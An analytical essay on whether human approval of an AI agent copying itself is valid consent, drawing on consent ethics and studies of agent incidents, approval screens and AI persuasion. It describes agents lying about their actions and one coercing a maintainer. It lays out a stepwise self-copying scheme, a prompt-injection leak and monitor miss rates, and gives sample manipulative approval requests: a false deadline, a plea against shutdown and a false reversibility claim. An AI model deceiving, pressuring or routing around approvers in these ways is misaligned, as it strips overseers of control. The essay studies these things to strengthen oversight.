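*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of AI agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. In 158 of the reports, the agent did confirmed harm, such as wiping a drive or overwriting source code. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused damage.

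The researchers traced each report to failures by the model, the surrounding software or the user, and many reports had more than one cause. The user's review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the user saw an uninformative prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. One example is a prompt to run a routine-looking setup script. Approving it permits all the code in the script, none of which appears in the prompt. The region B request has the same defect, because it names an operation but not the result.

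Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to allow everything. If they are right, bad prompts also led to some of the 80 cases of automatic approval, although we can't tell from the counts how many. Once those users had turned the prompts off, they would not have seen a better description. The 31 cases also don't measure how often uninformative prompts cause harm, because people post about disasters and nobody counted the similar prompts that people approved without incident.

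In the same study, where the report made the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and lied about what had happened in 11%. Ignorance was thus far more common than lying. An honest agent that can't tell what its command did to a folder may also be unable to inform an approver what a new copy will be able to access.

### Harm spread over several steps

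An accurate request can still omit what matters if the harm depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a supplier's note containing planted instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into a report file, and asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so someone who sees only this request will probably approve it.

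Self-copying can happen in the same way. An agent might ask on Monday to open a second cloud account for backups, on Tuesday to store the model files there, on Wednesday to save a set of credentials alongside them, and on Thursday to start a worker in that account. Each request has an innocent explanation, and a different employee might approve each one. By the end of Thursday the company has a full copy of the agent, though nobody was asked to approve copying it.

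The Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen that the same paper presents, is an attempt to make such a sequence visible. Its design follows four principles:

- The screen repeats the user's original instruction word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory.
- It shows the exact action that will run, taken from the system's own records instead of the agent's account.
- It combines the action with the relevant history in one statement of the consequence. In the invoice case, this tells the reviewer that the attachment contains data from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
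- It links every claim to the recorded events behind it and marks any gaps in the evidence.

The statement of the consequence does not label the action a violation. The reviewer still has to compare it with the instruction and decide.

To test the screen, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, every participant judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, which gave 960 decisions. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful requests that participants approved.

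| Interface | What it showed | Unsafe approval rate | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The original instruction and everything done so far as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

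Participants with the conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. Giving people the facts in a plain log reduced this to 32.5%, which accounted for most of the improvement. Organising those facts around the consequence, as the ledger did, may have helped further, but this is much less certain. After statistical adjustment, the ledger's unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than the log's. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference given the data and the model, ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. It includes zero, so the ledger may be no better than the log.

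The harmless requests have to count too, because a screen that made people refuse everything would have an unsafe approval rate of zero. Approvals of harmless requests were about six points lower with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. That seems a small drawback for a rule about self-copying, where wrongly approving a request usually does far more harm than needlessly refusing one.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publicly commit to an analysis before seeing the data. Half of the requests were harmful, whereas a real approver might go months without seeing a harmful one and pay less attention as a result. On harms that depended on a chain of several steps, the ledger did no better than the log, with participants approving 7 of 30 such requests on each. The four requests from Monday to Thursday form this kind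 of chain.

The ledger also depends on a monitor, which must detect the consequence before the screen can show it. In a separate test without participants, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. When some of the records were missing, it detected only about 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. The records that would matter most are those of a second account, and a company may well have only some of them.

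### The objection that nobody reads disclosures

Including eight facts and a history makes the prompt longer, and people often don't read prompts. One objection is therefore that disclosure mainly protects whoever wrote it, because the approver scrolls past the text but the log still records that they received it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It reports three small studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that browses the web. Participants in the first study found the agent's step-by-step record long and repetitive, and missed small errors that mattered. One believed from the record that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart held only two. For the last study, the researchers built a clearer display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.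 People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

This is a strong argument against showing approvers everything. The UK Supreme Court similarly held that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by bombarding a patient with technical information, or by routinely demanding a signature on a consent form. A materiality test excludes some information from a request as well as requiring some. Much of the agent's record, such as its account of each page it visited, would fail that test. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that people who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. This finding is a reason for the request to describe what the copy will be able to do and leave out most of how the agent arrived at the idea.

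The objection is also weaker than it seems. In the ledger experiment, people who received more facts took more than twice as long and approved far fewer harmful requests, so at least some of them were reading. But they were volunteers in a session of about 20 minutes, and the benefit may shrink over months of use as people get used to the prompts.

A request can also be shorter when less is at stake. A request for one more instance in the same account, with the same off switch and no ability to copy itself, could fit in a sentence, just as a surgeon does not need to explain that any operation can cause an infection. The region B request would need several lines, because nearly everything about that copy differs from what an engineer would assume.

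## How much the approver must understand

Even if the region B prompt had listed all eight facts and the employee had read every line before clicking Approve, the approval could still have been nominal. An engineer might take even a plain sentence like "The new worker can start further copies" to mean that the worker can add capacity to the migration, and miss that it can reproduce the whole agent.

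Understanding is a state of the person who decides, and it doesn't always depend on what others disclose to them. To adapt an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a patient who specialises in treating the disease they have hardly needs a doctor to explain the treatment.

Understanding the decision is also different from having technical expertise, and a less technical approver may understand it better. An engineer may be able to explain how inference software loads a model's weights without realising that this particular copy will run where the company can't shut it down. A manager who has never written code may know that approval will create a second system, in an account nobody watches, that can make more copies of itself.

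### Whether valid consent requires comprehension

Most codes of research ethics, and most philosophers who have written about consent, hold that researchers must disclose certain information because consent is valid only if the participant understands it. Critics call this the standard view. One set of international guidelines lists 26 items that researchers must disclose to every participant, and requires researchers to ensure that participants adequately understand them.

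In *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent*, Beauchamp (2017) takes informed consent to mean autonomous authorisation, a sense he had already defended with Faden and also used in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, his textbook with James Childress. On this view, people can't autonomously authorise something unless they understand what it is, its purpose, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. Dougherty (2020) points out in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* that these writers allow the understanding to come from any source, so a patient who didn't learn the facts from a doctor can still give valid consent.

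The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan criticized the standard view in 2003. A later version of the argument, *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007), argues that this view treats an ideal as a minimum requirement, makes researchers wholly responsible for whether participants understand, and, most importantly, would require stopping many studies that are otherwise ethical.

*Understanding, interests and informed consent* (Bromwich, 2014) limits Sreenivasan's alternative to trials that have passed ethics review, complied with the regulations and gone beyond the first phase of testing, and whose benefits to the participant outweigh the risks to them. Understanding helps people protect their interests, but in such a trial independent reviewers have already protected those interests. A participant who misunderstands the risks can therefore still give valid consent, as long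 as the researchers disclosed those risks.

Bromwich replies that hardly any trials qualify. Most collect data through extra scans, blood draws or lumbar punctures, which add risk without helping the participant. Bromwich also rejects Sreenivasan's suggestion that uninformed consent be treated like uninformed refusal. Someone who refuses a procedure out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but nobody has violated their rights, whereas someone who accepts it out of ignorance undergoes an intrusion they never really permitted.

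*What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) argues that consent requires a lot of disclosure but little understanding. The person must understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. The requester must disclose any information they know if they have reason to think it is relevant and judge that the person would reasonably expect to hear it.

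In their main argument, Millum and Bromwich compare two imaginary trials of a drug with several risks. In one, the researcher knows about risks A and B, discloses both, and adds that there may be unknown risks. In the other, the researcher also knows about risk C but makes the same disclosure. The participants understand the same things in both trials, yet only the first consent seems valid. Millum and Bromwich conclude that withholding C invalidates the second consent because it illegitimately controls the participant's decision.

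This shows convincingly that consent can be valid despite risks nobody knows about. It is weaker evidence that people can validly consent without understanding the risks they have been told about, because both participants understand everything the researcher says.

### An approver who misses the further copies

These theories give different answers about an approver who knows that a copy will start but not that it can copy itself again. Under the standard view, the approval very likely fails. Even if substantial understanding is enough, an approver who doesn't know that the copy can make unlimited further copies lacks it, because that fact is so important.

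Under Sreenivasan's argument, the approval would be valid if the request had clearly stated that the copy could reproduce itself and independent reviewers had already found the copy to be in the interests of those exposed to it. Few such copies would pass that review. If one did, most of the protection would come from the reviewers rather than the approver.

Millum and Bromwich argue that how much a person must understand depends on what their consent permits. They imagine a nurse who takes two pints of blood from a patient and defends this by saying the patient agreed to a blood draw. The patient agreed only to the small amount that such a request normally means. Likewise, someone who approves "a copy" has normally approved only one. If the permission is meant to cover further copies, the approver must understand that, because it is part of what they are permitting. If it covers only one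 copy, the possibility that this copy will make others without permission is a risk of the act. The approver need not understand that risk, as long as the request disclosed it.

A vaguer request can fail to obtain any consent. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) describes a patient, Vincent, who agrees to a needle in his arm, imagining the thin kind used for blood tests, when the doctor means a much larger biopsy needle. If Vincent took "needle" to cover any medical needle, he has consented to the large one, even if it surprises him. If he understood only the thin kind, he and the doctor failed to communicate, and he has consented to neither needle. The region B click resembles the second case, so it permitted nothing, not even the extra capacity the employee had in mind.

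Even this lenient theory requires more when the stakes are high. Millum and Bromwich describe Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial of a brain implant, barely skims the form and asks no questions. Billy may understand enough to give valid consent, but they think it would be wrong to enrol him. Researchers have a separate duty to promote good decisions, which grows with what the participant stands to lose. An AI requesting approval can't be relied on to carry out that duty, so the company would have to.

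All these arguments concern people who decide about their own bodies. One argument for leniency is that a patient who ignores a fair explanation is responsible for the result. That doesn't apply when an approver decides for others, as a trustee does. The other is that requiring comprehension would block valuable research, but a company with no approver who understands a proposed copy can usually wait or find someone who does. The standard view therefore suits approvers better than it suits patients, though approvers should have to understand only the material facts, not the engineering behind them.

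### What trial participants understand

The best evidence on how much people understand when they consent comes from medical research. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants, including parents or guardians deciding for a child.

| Element of consent | Share who understood it |
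|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The potential risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% |
| The study was comparing treatments | 62.9% |
| Some people might receive a placebo (an inactive treatment) | 53.3% |
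| Chance decided who received which treatment | 52.1% |

Only 54.9% could name at least one risk. Understanding had not improved over 30 years, despite the attention to consent. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), a later review, also describes patients' comprehension as limited.

The individual rates are rough, since results varied widely between studies. Some researchers questioned people immediately after they consented and others waited months or years, so part of the failure is forgetting. On the other hand, the share who understood *every* element was presumably lower than most of the figures in the table.

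The two lowest rates are for placebos and random assignment, the features that most clearly separate a trial from ordinary treatment. In 1982, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and colleagues reported on interviews with psychiatric patients who had not grasped this difference. The patients tended to believe that a study, like treatment, existed mainly to serve their own medical needs. *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007) traces the term "therapeutic misconception" to that work.

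Appelbaum's group later surveyed 88 participants in psychiatric research. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*, 60% did not know that their treatment was assigned at random, and half expected researchers to adjust their dose to their needs. Someone can understand each sentence on a consent form and still make these mistakes, because they interpret the whole form using a wrong idea of what is going on.

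Tam and colleagues found that 62.4% of participants had no therapeutic misconception, but defined the misconception as not realising that the treatment might fail, which is not quite Appelbaum's definition. Henderson and colleagues complain that researchers never agreed on a definition.

An approver could make a similar mistake about a copy. An engineer who assumes that everything in the request serves the migration will read the automatic restart as protection against crashes and the second account as a backup. These readings are reasonable, but they overlook that both features make the copy harder to stop. The engineer could correctly answer a question about each fact and still misunderstand their combined effect.

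Misunderstanding what is being approved is worse than getting a number wrong. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (2023) describes Horng and Grady's distinction between misconception and "misestimation", which means misjudging the size of a risk or benefit. They consider a misconception always ethically problematic, whereas the importance of a misestimation depends on its size and the patient's circumstances. An approver who thinks a lasting copy is temporary capacity has a misconception about what they are approving, while one who slightly underestimates the cost of the rented processors has made a misestimation that probably doesn't matter.

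However, correcting a misconception doesn't necessarily change a person's decision. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (2017) describes an experiment with imaginary trials, in which an explanation emphasising their scientific purpose lowered average misconception scores from 30.9 to 24.9. Of the people who received the explanation, 52.4% were willing to take part, compared with 56.3% of those who didn't. That difference could easily be chance, but with only 154 people, the experiment could also have missed a real effect.

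### What software practitioners understand

People who work with software might understand what they are approving better than patients, who are ill, often frightened and rarely experts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked such people about the permission requests they receive from AI agents. The researchers interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August, then used the answers to write a survey that 115 others completed, 107 of whom were asked about permissions.

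In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood how their agents behaved, while almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The difference may come from the format, since interviewees could explain themselves at length. The researchers also warn that people usually overrate their own understanding. In the survey sample, 62.6% sometimes questioned whether agents were doing what they claimed, so many of the confident respondents also had doubts.

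Interviewees mostly understood what they could see, such as changed files and logs. One knew the basic principles of machine learning but not what the programming tool was doing in the background. Another couldn't tell what sub-agents (helpers that an agent starts for parts of a job) were doing or what instructions they had. This lack of understanding is worrying for anyone who has to approve copies.

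Practitioners judged requests partly by the type of action. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to allow an agent to read files without changing them, and 69.2% were less willing to let it delete files. Many had absolute limits:

- 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data.
- 58.9% would never give it access to email or other personal information.
- 56.1% would never give it administrator rights.

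They also asked whether a request made sense for the task, and 67.3% were less likely to approve one that did not. The region B prompt would pass most of these sensible checks because it mentions no deletion, personal data or administrator rights, and extra capacity makes sense during a migration. The few interviewees who refuse to let agents touch cloud environments at all might have rejected it.

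Many respondents did not read requests closely. Just under half (47.7%) said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed, and 20.6% approved by default. Skimmers who look only at the title or the command would see very little of a request to self-copy.

Several interviewees misjudged what a permission would lead to. One approved an action, and the agent did something they hadn't expected. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. The permission covered those changes, but the user had pictured something narrower. After an interviewee turned down several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether that route respected the refusals. An approver who denies a copy might similarly assume they have ruled out every way of making one.

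Salerno and colleagues recruited people through personal contacts and social media and relied on what they remembered and chose to report, so the percentages don't describe practitioners in general. They also didn't test anyone's understanding of a real request. The study gives good reasons not to treat a technical job or an approver's confidence as proof of understanding.

### When nobody can foresee what a copy will do

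Sometimes the approver can't find out what a copy will do because nobody knows. A copy runs on the same weights as the original, but its behavior also depends on the instructions, data and people it encounters, which no engineer can fully list in advance. If it can make further copies, their behavior is unpredictable too.

An approver might accept a known risk, such as a small chance that a copy will corrupt a backup that the company can restore. A patient does the same when agreeing to an operation after hearing how often it goes wrong. As long as the risk falls on the company, there is little reason to doubt the approval.

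Blind approval, at the other extreme, is telling an agent to make whatever copies it needs without considering what those might be. In an example from Dougherty, Cameron agrees to be surprised by Taylor. If the surprise is a punch, Cameron can reasonably object that this was not what they had in mind. Dougherty tentatively concludes that such consent covers only the kinds of act that the person implicitly understood it to include. On this view, blind approval would permit some ordinary extra instances, but not a copy unlike any the approver had imagined.

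Acknowledged ignorance falls between these cases. The approver knows that nobody can predict what the copy will do and approves the copying anyway. Medical research depends on this kind of consent, since many trials aim to discover unknown risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that some philosophers accept consent from patients who know they understand a treatment poorly and still prefer it.

Dougherty sets a stricter limit, using the example of a medic who finds a refugee trapped in a collapsing shelter. Moving the refugee carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Waiting for engineers would make the rescue safe, but the shelter has a 10% chance of collapsing first and killing the refugee. A third option would crush the refugee's foot. They share no language, so the medic can only gesture, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up to being moved. Dougherty argues that this consent is invalid, even though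 the medic has disclosed everything possible, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives.

On Dougherty's account, people can accept risks whose *nature* they don't understand if they know roughly how likely and how bad the outcomes are. For example, a patient may not understand an explanation of some side effects but know that they are common and minor.

An approver who acknowledges not knowing what a copy will do can still understand enough to approve it if something limits the damage. If the copy runs for a week on an isolated machine with no credentials, the worst likely result is a wasted week of computing, assuming the isolation holds. A copy that can reproduce itself from an unwatched account has no such limit. Accepting that the outcome "could be very bad" isn't enough in that case, because the approver still doesn't know even roughly how likely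 that outcome is.

Deciding how much the approver must understand is harder when the copying can't be undone. A trial participant can withdraw, and researchers can stop a trial that turns out to be dangerous. Millum and Bromwich note that the invalidity of consent still matters after someone has innocently acted on it, if the effects can be undone. An owner who gave away a garden tool after mishearing a request would have grounds to ask for it back. A company that discovers an approval was invalid could likewise shut down the copies, but only if it can still find them all.

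When the harm would also fall on strangers, the approver's willingness to take the risk matters even less, since people can waive only their own claims. One could object that people regularly decide for others without knowing the consequences, as when parents enrol children in trials of new drugs, and that refusing to act can also be dangerous, as it is for the refugee. But Dougherty doesn't think the thumbs-up justifies moving the refugee. Because valid consent is impossible, the medic has to do whatever is in the refugee's best interests.

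An emergency copy could be defensible on the same grounds. If a hospital's systems were failing, an administrator might let an agent copy itself to a spare site without being able to predict everything the copy would do there. The patients' need for working systems and the lack of a safer option could justify this. The administrator's signature would show who made the decision, but it could not make an unjustified risk to the patients acceptable.

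In an ordinary case like region B, waiting delays the work by a few days. An approver who admits they don't know what the copy will do should therefore refuse it if the possible harm is irreversible, falls on other people and has no known limit. The agent can then ask for a more restricted copy that the company knows how to stop.

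## Manipulation by the AI that asks

An approver can understand exactly what a copy will do and still approve it for a bad reason that the AI supplied. Suppose the region B request accurately described the second account, the automatic restart and the further copies, then added that the company would lose its database unless someone approved within a minute. If the agent invented the emergency, it manipulated the employee into approving a copy they understood.

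### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Faden and Beauchamp sort influences by how much they control a person. Rational persuasion never controls anyone, because it offers reasons the listener is free to weigh and reject, while coercion always does, because it relies on a credible threat of harm too severe to resist. Manipulation covers most of what lies between, such as rigging someone's options, distorting their information or playing on their emotions. It varies in strength, and on this account it undermines consent only when it is hard to resist. Most people can resist a flattering remark, for example, and still decide freely.

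Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, which is possible without making a false statement. Faden and Beauchamp treat it as manipulation of a person's information. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even when every disclosed fact is true, and that displays of emotion can sway people in a negotiation.

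At least one AI agent has tried something closer to coercion. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a reversal (Anthropic, 2026). An agent that threatened to do the same to an employee who refused to let it copy itself would be attempting coercion. Hardly anyone would defend an approval obtained this way, so the difficult cases are those without threats.

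Philosophers disagree about what makes those cases manipulative. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, without the person realising it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that exposes manipulative tactics, uses a definition for AI that also requires the system's *objective* to be hidden from the user. An agent could meet the first definition but not the second if it openly stated its goal of finishing the migration by Friday, yet chose its wording because earlier approvers clicked faster when they saw it.

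Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what they should be, for example by giving them a false belief, or more fear or guilt than the situation deserves. Manipulation in this sense doesn't have to be secret. The standard is the manipulator's own idea of what the other person ought to believe and feel, so someone who passes on an honest mistake isn't manipulating anyone.

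Guilt trips support Noggle's view, because the target often sees exactly what is going on and gives in anyway. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) says the most influential view in the field is that manipulation is hidden influence, but it treats covertness as only a proxy for manipulation, which can backfire. An approval rule that checked only for hidden tricks would miss an agent that sends the same pleading request 20 times.

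### Manipulation without intent

Noggle's standard is hard to apply to AI, because it is unclear whether an AI system has any idea of what an approver ought to feel. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) avoids this problem by describing manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would help it score well on whatever it optimises. A recommender system, for example, can have an incentive to make its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged.

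Intent in this sense doesn't require consciousness. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* adopts a definition under which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Under this definition, the region B agent intends to leave out the second account if its reasoning includes the thought that employees tend to refuse requests that mention one, so it had better not mention it.

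An agent that never reasons about the approver is harder to classify. Suppose a company trains its agents partly on which requests employees approved. Short, soothing requests get more approvals than alarming ones, so the agents learn to write short, soothing requests. The training creates an incentive to mislead people, and the requests systematically do so, but nobody planned this and the agents may have no plan either. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system able to influence people easily will often have an incentive to do so, because its rewards tend to depend on what people do.

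Whether a misleading request counts as manipulation matters for blame but much less for the approval, since the wording has bypassed the employee's judgement either way. An approval rule can therefore depend on how the request affected the approver's decision, without settling what the AI intended. Evidence of intent would still help an investigator, because an AI that planned one misleading request has probably planned others.

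### Four ways to ask for region B

Suppose the agent had added one sentence to its original request:

> Region B has spare capacity, and a worker there would finish the migration by Friday.

This sentence could be entirely true. It states a real benefit that an approver would want to know about, but leaves out everything that counts against the copy. It would be ordinary persuasion if a full list of the material facts followed it. On its own, it encourages the employee to believe that the request is only about capacity. If the agent left out the other facts to get approval, it deceived the employee without saying anything false.

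> Approve within 60 seconds or the migration will fail.

An agent might falsely tell an employee that its request to copy itself must be approved within 60 seconds, when waiting would delay the job until Monday. This lie misrepresents what happens if the employee does nothing, and it discourages them from checking the claim. A real 60-second deadline would leave the employee just as little time, but mentioning it would not be manipulation. The approval might still be nominal because the employee had no chance to think.

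> If this worker shuts down, I will lose everything I have learned here. Please let me continue in region B.

The sympathy request is the most difficult of these. It may be accurate, if the agent keeps notes that the company deletes at the end of the job, and the employee can see that it appeals to pity. On Noggle's account, whether the request is manipulative depends on whether pity is appropriate. Pity is misplaced if the agent has no experiences, because then it can't suffer, but a little concern is reasonable if it might have them.

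An employee's pity for an agent that asks to copy itself doesn't affect whether anyone can stop the copy or whose records it can read. An employee who feels sorry for the agent can still give a good approval if they check the facts and find the copy harmless. But if they approve a copy they would otherwise have refused, because refusing felt cruel, they have put the agent's plea ahead of the interests of everyone else the copy could affect, and a trustee would be faulted for doing the same.

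> You can undo this at any time.

This is false, because the copy restarts automatically and can start others. It is probably the most damaging of the four, since people sensibly take less care over decisions they can reverse, and the employee therefore has less reason to check anything else. The agent may have written it in good faith, having confused switching off one process with removing every copy. That would be an error rather than deception, but the employee would be just as wrong about what they were approving.

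### When manipulation voids an approval

The philosophical debate about deception and consent has mostly concerned sex. In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), Dougherty argues that people waive only the rights they intend to waive, so deceiving someone about a deal-breaker makes their consent invalid. A deal-breaker is any feature of the encounter that the person is unwilling to accept, however trivial it seems to others. For example, someone who is unwilling to sleep with a married person has not validly consented to sex with one who claimed to be single, even if they said yes. By the same reasoning, an employee who would never allow a copy that the company can't recall has not validly approved one by agreeing to a request that falsely said the copy could be undone.

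Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, agree that such deception invalidates consent but think Dougherty's explanation is too broad. If consent is invalid whenever what happens differs from what the person was willing to accept, then ignorance invalidates it just as a lie does, even when nobody could have known the truth. They object instead to the deceiver's illegitimate control over the decision, as they did with the researcher who kept quiet about risk C.

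The two explanations differ on whether an approval still holds when something unforeseeable goes wrong. Suppose a fault that nobody could have known about would stop the off switch from working in region B, and the employee would have refused if they had known. Dougherty's explanation implies that the approval never covered this copy, while Bromwich and Millum's implies that it did and the result was unfortunate. Bromwich and Millum's answer seems better, because otherwise nobody could rely on an approval. The company should still shut the copy down once it learns about the fault.

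Bromwich and Millum also differ from Dougherty about private deal-breakers. An employee might refuse anything hosted in region B because a hated former colleague works there. If the agent doesn't know this and says nothing about the colleague, Bromwich and Millum would let the approval stand, while under Dougherty's explanation it would be void. Dougherty's view is attractive for sexual consent because a person may refuse a partner for any reason at all, but an approver who decides on behalf of others doesn't have that freedom. Deception should therefore count against an approval only if it concerns a *material* fact, regardless of how strongly this particular approver feels about it.

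It isn't always clear whether the truth would have changed the approver's decision. The prudent-approver test suits facts that are missing by accident. When the requesting AI deliberately deceived the approver, it makes more sense to presume that the deception mattered. An agent that plans a lie about reversibility presumably does so because the truth seemed less likely to win approval, and the company that deployed it is in a poor position to argue that the lie made no difference. The presumption should give way if the approver saw through the lie and approved anyway, because then the lie didn't influence the decision.

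Emotional pressure needs a different test, since there may be no false belief to correct. Faden and Beauchamp ask how hard the influence was to resist, which is a reasonable test. One sad sentence probably wouldn't void an approval, but weeks of pleading from an agent that an employee has grown fond of might.

#### Does it matter who gains?

The AI that misleads the approver is usually the one asking to copy itself. But an outsider could plant false information in the files the AI reads, and the AI could then pass on a lie it didn't create. Contract law often treats these two cases differently. People can usually escape a contract if the other party deceived them, but if a third person did, the contract may stand to protect an innocent party who relied on it.

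Protecting people who relied on the approval does not outweigh the safety of strangers whose records the copy can read, so deception about a material fact should void the approval, whoever was behind it. An approver should still consider who gains when deciding how much to trust the request, just as lawyers face special rules when they stand to benefit from a client's agreement. An AI gains in this sense if a copy would help with the task it is pursuing, even if the AI has no welfare.

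#### The Beijing red line on deception

The Beijing statement's rule on self-copying still needs to deal with manipulation, because the statement's separate red line on deception is narrow. As IDAIS worded it, no AI system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other red lines. The employee in the region B case is neither a designer nor a regulator, and a single misleading request is not consistent deception.

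If approval obtained by manipulation counted as "explicit human approval", an AI could comply with both red lines by deceiving one ordinary employee once. It is hard to believe the signatories wanted this. The approval rule itself has to exclude such approvals, because nothing else in the statement does.

### Every competent request persuades

One could object that this treats good writing as manipulation. Anyone who asks for something, such as an engineer asking a manager for a new server, chooses what to mention first, leaves most things out and hopes for a yes. Even a bare list of facts has an order, and "the off switch works 99% of the time" leaves a different impression from "the off switch fails 1% of the time", though both are true.

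No description of a request is completely neutral, and a rule that voided every approval the agent had hoped for would void all of them. Persuasion usually differs from manipulation in that it would still work if the person knew how the agent was influencing them. An employee who approved a copy after the agent mentioned a Friday deadline would have reason to reconsider on learning that the agent made the deadline up, but not on learning that the agent mentioned it because it was real.

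This test works poorly for guilt, since people can know they are giving in to guilt and still give in. It also works poorly when there are too many arguments to check. Suppose an agent answers a doubtful employee with 30 accurate points in favour of the copy, delivered faster than anyone could check them. Each point is a reason the employee could look into, but they can't look into all 30, and may give up and click Approve because the case seems overwhelming. This is probably closer to manipulation than the points themselves suggest, and the experimental evidence gives some reason to worry about it.

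### How well AI persuades people

Salvi and colleagues, in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, it changed minds more effectively than the human debaters did. A larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that supplying information was the most persuasive strategy, and that conversations with more checkable factual claims changed people's opinions more.

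*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics and got paid time to research them.

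| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinions, compared with the control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

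Of the participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. An approver inclined to refuse an AI's request to copy itself is in roughly the same position as those opponents.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did only as well as the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

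The most worrying result for approvals is that participants could barely tell when they were hearing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims made people feel just as well informed as true ones. An approver might therefore easily miss a false sentence about reversibility, particularly among dozens of true ones.

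When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about political opinions, but it wouldn't help much with an approval, because the AI needs the employee's agreement only when they click, and the copy already exists by the time they have second thoughts.

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment let participants donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by about 21p compared with the control, and professional fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by about 7p. People will evidently act on what an AI tells them when the stakes are small. But most people already approve of donating to a well-known charity, and nobody had told the participants that their job was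 to guard against bad requests.

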